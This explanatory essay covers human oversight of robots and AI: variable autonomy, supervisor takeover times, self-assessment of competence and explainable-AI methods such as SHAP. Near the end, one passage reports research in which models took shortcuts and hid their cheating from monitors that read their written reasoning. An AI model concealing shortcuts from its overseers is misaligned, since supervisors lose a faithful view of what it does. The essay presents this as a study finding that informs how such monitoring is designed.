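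The white paper's ethical and legal checks would help with tracking, and its requirement for a competent, responsible person comes close to tracing. But learning makes tracing harder. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's interview *AI in hazardous environments*, Beyerer explains that operators struggle to judge how learning has changed a system's competence. When a system works alone for months or years, nobody can predict how much its experience will change it. The white paper recommends recording everything and letting people decide afterwards which data to use for training, partly because some human interventions will have been bad. This is sensible between missions, but it offers little protection if the robot is already learning unattended under the sea.

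### Can the supervisor take over in time?

The more a robot can do alone, the less its supervisor has to do, and the less they may know about the situation when it needs help. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, which then failed. Poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The researchers thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working on the task to passively following it.

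In a 1999 experiment by Endsley and David Kaber, thirty people worked on a simulated control task at various levels of automation. When the automation failed, people recovered less well if it had been carrying out the task for them. But they had higher situation awareness and a lower workload when the automation chose between options. So it matters which part of a task the machine does, as well as how much. Beyerer and colleagues cite the study as an example of a scale of autonomy, but they don't use its findings on how well people take over when automation fails.

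Driving simulator studies indicate how long it can take a person to resume control. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they had to react to an obstacle. With less time, drivers decided faster but generally reacted worse. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency.

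These times don't apply directly to rescue robots. A tracked robot can often stop and wait while its supervisor studies the video, which a car on a motorway can't do. A drone with a nearly empty battery is more like the car, because it can't wait long.

The white paper's answer is the situation-awareness component, which must supply the right information at the right time and in a suitable form. This is more a requirement than a solution, since the paper gives no design, time limit or test for it. The authors also expect that in fields such as disaster relief, people will have to watch these systems constantly for the foreseeable future. Constant watching may keep the supervisor better informed, but it uses up the attention that autonomy was supposed to free. It doesn't solve the problem of passivity either, because someone who only watches is still not doing the task.

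In the worked example, a badly informed supervisor has the same effect as a bad link. If their help raises the chance of success in rubble only to 0.94, the gain is 4 percentage points, and the robot does better alone. A competence analysis should therefore estimate the supervisor's readiness as well as the robot's ability. A team could also let supervisors steer on easy ground to keep them alert and in practice. With the numbers above, that would lower the chance of success by 1.8 percentage points per stretch, which might be worthwhile if it saves a robot later.

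In the platform's interview, Beyerer says that even experienced operators can't always recognise a problem and intervene in time, so the system must detect it for them. This approach depends mostly on how well the system can detect its own limits.

### Do systems know their limits?

Some of the evidence comes from language models rather than robots. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. The models did this well overall, but their estimates were less reliable on new kinds of task.

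*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) came closer to a competence analysis, for robots whose plans come from a language model. The robot asks a person for help when more than one next step seems plausible. The researchers set the threshold for plausibility using sample tasks, which gives a statistical guarantee of a chosen success rate, but only if later tasks resemble the samples.

Both results are least reassuring for unfamiliar conditions, which a disaster area is likely to present. Having the robot ask for help more often doesn't fully solve the problem, because it may keep interrupting its supervisor about tasks it could have done alone. Unlike a language model that only answers questions, a robot can often measure whether an action worked, for example by checking whether its gripper is holding anything. Even so, a team shouldn't trust a robot's confidence until it has compared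 that confidence with the robot's results in similar conditions.

### Later work on robots and agents

The platform returned to variable autonomy in 2025 with *KI in der Robotik*, a white paper by Beyerer and Kirchner on robots that learn by interacting with people. It describes how such a robot can become more independent in stages. A person first steers the robot or demonstrates a task. The robot then proposes actions for the person to approve, and later acts by itself, with the person correcting it when necessary. Eventually it asks the person only when it has a problem or is unsure. If it meets a bigger challenge, it can return to an earlier stage. Feedback from each stage helps update the robot's AI model.

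This gives variable autonomy a training method that the 2021 white paper only hinted at. The method still depends on a competence analysis, because the robot has to detect when a challenge exceeds its abilities. The supervisor also gets less practice as the robot improves. The 2025 paper lists seamless switching between levels of autonomy as a subject for further research, so the white paper's central idea was still unfinished.

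One of the paper's use cases shows a simpler division of labour. German coastal waters contain about 1.6 million tonnes of munitions from the world wars. Because communication under water is limited, some uncrewed vehicles already collect survey data without human intervention. Munitions experts then read out the data and classify the finds, mostly by hand. The vehicle has a lot of autonomy during the search, and the experts can assess the finds afterwards without time pressure.

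Beyerer and Kirchner also recommend a safeguard that doesn't depend on the robot's self-assessment. Software separate from the AI checks each action against fixed rules during operation and either releases or blocks it. Physical design can also limit what a robot does. Mechanical stops in a wearable robot can prevent the motors from turning a person's shoulder too far, whatever the AI has learned. Such limits can block mistakes the robot makes with high confidence, which a competence analysis would miss, but only if someone foresaw the danger and added a rule or stop for it.

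The 2021 workflow could also help with the chains of errors that the platform's 2026 white paper on AI agents warns about. Suppose an agent has to complete 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. If nobody catches any mistakes, it will complete all 20 correctly only about 82% of the time. Under the workflow, the agent would check the result of each step before starting the next. It could then stop after the first mistake and ask for help, if it can tell that the result is wrong.

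## Explaining AI results to the people who must judge them

When a robot asks for help or a program recommends refusing a loan, somebody has to judge whether the machine is right. That is hard with a neural network, because even its developers usually can't trace how it got from the input to the result. Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods that make an AI system's results or inner workings understandable to people. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's news release *Comprehensible AI*, Ute Schmid, a computer scientist at Bamberg, calls traceability "an essential prerequisite for human control and supervision."

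The release introduced *Nachvollziehbare KI*, a June 2025 white paper by Schmid, Wojciech Samek of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and four co-authors. The paper advises developers to decide who needs an explanation, what it should cover and what it is for before choosing how to give it. It also warns that XAI can explain only some aspects of a model's behaviour, and that many uses don't need an explanation. People trust a guide dog without knowing how it recognises a zebra crossing, because they trust its trainers.

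### Who needs which explanation

Samek and Schmid distinguish three groups. Developers and AI researchers want to test and improve a model, mostly during training. Laypeople and consumers want to know whether they can rely on a result that affects them. A mixed group, which includes doctors, product managers and auditors, has both aims. Seven fictional people illustrate the differences:

| Person | Purpose of the explanation | What suits them |
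|---|---|---|
| Model architect, AI researcher | Finding faults in the data and model; understanding how the model works | Several complementary methods, with scores for the quality of each explanation |
| Hospital doctor | Acting on a suggestion or challenging it under time pressure | Examples such as typical cases, and a way to send corrections back |
| Chemist looking for antibiotics | Finding new hypotheses | Detailed explanations, for example of which part of a molecule probably kills bacteria |
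| Product manager | Turning users' needs into requirements for the model | Examples, expert knowledge, or a simple pointer to the data used |
| Auditor | Checking a system against a list of criteria | Explanations of the data, model and results, with test scores |
| Bank customer | Understanding a refusal and knowing what to change | Comparable cases with a different outcome, typical cases, highlighted images |

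Nobody in the table supervises an AI system as their main job, though the doctor comes closest. A footnote adds machine operators and managers to the mixed group, but the paper doesn't explain what they need.

Criterion 5 of the platform's 2020 workplace paper had already called for different levels of transparency depending on task and role. A maintenance worker may only need to know which sensor reading set off a warning, while the engineer responsible for the model needs to know how it weighs all the readings. This is sensible, but whoever sets the levels also decides what other people don't get to see. Employees who receive only the simple explanation can't check whether it is true, so someone they trust, such as an expert working for the works council, should have access to the detailed one.

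### Explaining a single result

A loan officer usually wants to know why the model produced this result for this applicant, which calls for a local explanation, or an explanation of a single result. Many local methods estimate how much each feature of the input contributed. LIME, for example, creates slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's prediction for each one and fits a simple formula to the predictions closest to the original. The weights in the formula show which features mattered for cases like this one. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation works backwards through a neural network, dividing the result among the neurons in each layer until it reaches the input. For a photo, this produces a heat map of the pixels that mattered.

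LIME needs only inputs and outputs. For commercial models that outsiders can't open up, methods of this kind are the only option.

Samek and Schmid also list SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. They don't work through a calculation, but a loan model with two features and invented numbers is enough to show the idea. Suppose the model predicts a default risk of 0.20 when it has neither the applicant's income nor their debts. With income only, it predicts 0.35, with debt only 0.30, and with both 0.60. SHAP has to divide the increase of 0.40 between the two features. The amount each adds depends on which one comes first, so the method averages over both orders:

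| Order | Added by income | Added by debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 |
| Debt first | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.175 |

The averages add up to 0.40. Income alone adds 0.15 and debt alone adds 0.10, so the remaining 0.15 arises only from the combination. SHAP gives half of it to each feature, so the loan officer can't see from the averages that the two interact.

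The officer can conclude from these figures that both features raised the prediction for this applicant, income somewhat more than the other. This helps the officer decide what to check. If the applicant has just started a better-paid job and the bank still has the old salary on file, the officer has good reason to distrust the 0.60.

The officer can't conclude that a low income causes people to default, because the model has only learned that the two tend to occur together. The risk also wouldn't necessarily fall by 0.225 if the applicant earned more. Removing the income figure while keeping the debt figure lowers the prediction by 0.30, and an actual pay rise could have a larger or smaller effect. The officer also can't tell from the values whether the prediction is accurate or fair, because they would add up correctly even if the model were terrible.

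Real models have more features, which makes the calculation much longer. Ten features can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so software usually estimates the values. It also has to simulate a missing feature, often by filling in values from other applicants. Using a different comparison group can change the result.

A counterfactual is probably more helpful to the applicant. It describes a similar case that would have had a different outcome, such as the same person with smaller debts. In the white paper, a bank customer called Tobias learns from a counterfactual which factors led the bank to refuse him a loan and how they would have to change for him to get it. He can also check whether the bank has the right data about him.

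Samek and Schmid say this allows Tobias to act, but they also point out that AI models and XAI methods often rest on correlations, which makes them a poor guide to action. Both points can be true, because the same model may approve Tobias if he pays off some debt, whether or not he has become less likely to default. Even the approval is uncertain if the bank has since replaced the model.

Banks may have to explain such decisions anyway. Samek and Schmid cite a February 2025 ruling by the European Court of Justice on EU data protection law. The ruling gives people a right to a concise, understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that an automated system applied to their data to reach a result. A bare list of Shapley values would probably not be enough. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers should also be able to interpret a high-risk system's output, although the Act never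 uses the term "explainable AI".

### Explaining and correcting a whole model

Developers and auditors also need global explanations, which describe how a model behaves in general. One method is to measure how much each feature contributes across the whole data set. If postcodes matter a lot in a loan model, they may be standing in for religion or ethnic origin. Another method is to train a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to imitate the complex one. People can read the tree, but its explanation is wrong wherever the two models differ.

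Newer methods look inside the network. Concept-based methods measure how much a concept people recognise, such as an eye in a picture, contributes to a prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify which groups of artificial neurons represent a concept and how these groups work together. Samek and Schmid think large generative models will need such approaches, because many older methods no longer work at that size or soon reach their limits. They also advise developers to check first whether a simpler model that people can follow directly would be enough.

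Explanations can also help developers repair a model. Suppose an X-ray model has learned to predict pneumonia from a label that one hospital prints on its images, because that hospital treats many severe cases. The white paper's correction cycle would go as follows:

1. Developers use heat maps to find the weakness, in this case that the label is driving the predictions.
2. They locate its source in the training images and in the neurons that respond to the label.
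3. They correct the model. They can remove the labels from the images and train it again, or they can switch off the neurons responsible.
4. They test whether the label still affects predictions and whether the correction has removed anything the model needs.

Switching off neurons avoids retraining, which is expensive for large models. The last step is especially important with this method because the same neurons may also respond to something useful, such as the edge of a rib. Easy-to-use toolkits for such repairs are still a research goal, and hospitals can't buy them yet.

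Interactive XAI lets people who aren't developers correct a model. An expert sees a prediction with its explanation and can reject either one. A factory inspector might agree that a part is defective but object that the highlighted "scratch" is only a reflection. The system adds this correction to its data and trains again. Samek and Schmid cite applied studies in which such feedback improved models for detecting cancer and industrial defects. But careless feedback introduces errors, and if the explanation misrepresents the model, the inspector may correct a mistake that the model never made.

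### Medicine and transport

The platform is strictest about medicine. In *Sichere KI-Systeme für die Medizin* (2020), Müller-Quade wants doctors to be able to question an AI's result and get correct reasons they can interpret. They must not adopt the result without weighing it alongside their own knowledge and experience. A confidence score cannot replace reasons, because neural networks trained for the same task can report high confidence in contradictory answers.

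One of the paper's examples also shows a limit of explanations. An AI assistant has identified lung cancer on a CT scan and recommends an MRI scan to look for further tumours. This is the right advice for most patients, but people with large tattoos in certain pigments risk burns in the scanner. If the model has no data on tattoos, a list of the features it used won't include them. The doctor has to notice the omission, which requires medical knowledge.

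Health workers seem to want fairly modest explanations of AI results. *KI für Gesundheitsfachkräfte* (Budde, 2023) reports on a workshop with 50 participants, who weren't a representative sample. Some feared that they lacked the skills to check AI recommendations critically. Participants also wanted to influence the result, which the paper links to meaningful human control. The paper concludes that staff should be able to understand a recommendation well enough to spot possible errors, but don't need access to the algorithm. Müller-Quade similarly warns that maximum traceability could flood doctors and patients with information.

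Bahlmann, Felix and Hahn, in *Vertrauen in KI-basierte Mobilität* (2024), think a rough explanation is enough for most passengers, for example that a car has slowed down because the traffic ahead is hard to make out. More detail during the journey would overwhelm them. Engineers and authorities need fuller explanations before approval, to find faults and support the safety case, and after an accident, to establish what happened and who is liable.

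Bahlmann and colleagues also present an argument for relying mainly on tests. A driving examiner watches learners drive and doesn't ask how their brains recognise a cyclist. Engineers could likewise test an AI in many scenarios and use explanations mainly to find out why it failed. This works well for a passenger, who can't do much with an explanation at 100 km/h, but less well for a doctor. A test may show that a system is right about 95% of patients, but the doctor needs to know whether the patient in the room is one of the other 5%. The need for an explanation therefore seems to depend both on how dangerous a mistake would be and on whether someone can still act on the explanation.

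The mobility paper's other reason for caution is that better explainability usually reduces performance. That is true when engineers replace a powerful model with a simpler one. Methods such as SHAP take computing time and development work, but they don't make the model's predictions less accurate because they leave the model unchanged.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation improves oversight only if it helps people accept right results and reject wrong ones. Bahlmann and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have tested whether explainable models achieve this. Citing research on clinical decision support, Budde warns of automation bias in doctors, who tend to agree with a more accurate model and may look for information that confirms its advice instead of seeking other opinions.

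The experimental evidence is fairly discouraging. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 US clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Predictions from a standard AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when accompanied by heat maps. Deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-rays, but this clue that something was wrong didn't protect the clinicians much.

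Written explanations from language models can increase overreliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people who answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers, even though the answers were no more accurate.

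Explanations can help if they make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to verify. This fits the finding about sources, since a reader can open a source and see whether it supports the answer but has much less to check in a fluent paragraph of reasons.

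Samek and Schmid want explanations to calibrate trust, so that people trust a system neither too much nor too little, but they say the link between explanations and trust isn't straightforward. An explanation that people don't immediately understand can make them distrust a system that is working well.

### When the explanation itself is wrong

Even a careful reader will be misled by an explanation that misdescribes the model. Samek and Schmid describe two measures of an explanation's quality, faithfulness and robustness. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches the model's behaviour. Developers can test the faithfulness of a heat map by blanking out the pixels it marks as important. If the prediction hardly changes, those pixels weren't important. Robustness is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the output stays similar. Robustness alone isn't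 enough, because an explanation can be wrong in the same way every time.

Asking a chatbot how it reached an answer doesn't solve this problem. Its explanation is also generated text, and Samek and Schmid warn that it can be as unreliable as the answer.

Supervisors can learn something from the reasoning that language models write out before they answer, but they need to compare it with what the model actually did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model had improved. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting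 Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) had already shown that a model penalised for writing about its plans to cheat could learn to hide them and keep cheating. Google cites its training run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### What the platform recommends

Samek and Schmid offer options for researchers, companies, university teachers and policymakers. Researchers could develop methods that scale to large generative models, and work with companies to build toolkits for correcting models without retraining. Researchers could also let users adapt explanations to their needs, standardise terminology across disciplines, develop common benchmarks and run more studies with users. University teachers could teach more XAI in AI and data science degrees, presenting it as an engineering tool, and encourage students to explore how models behave. Policymakers could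 fund projects that involve the people affected, and reward interdisciplinary research.

Companies could use explainable AI (XAI) to improve their products, help specialists and customers understand each other, and stand out from competitors. They could also state how easy a model is to understand in its model card, a short document that describes the model.

User studies matter most for oversight, and the white paper should have assigned them to the companies that deploy these systems as well as to researchers. It advises companies to use XAI to win trust, which gives them a reason to prefer persuasive explanations. Müller-Quade had already made a more useful suggestion in 2020, which was to run usability tests of how critically people read an AI's results.

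A bank could run such a test by adding past cases with known outcomes to its loan officers' work, including some the model got wrong, and showing explanations to only half the officers. If the explanations make officers more confident but no better at catching errors, the bank should change or remove the explanations.
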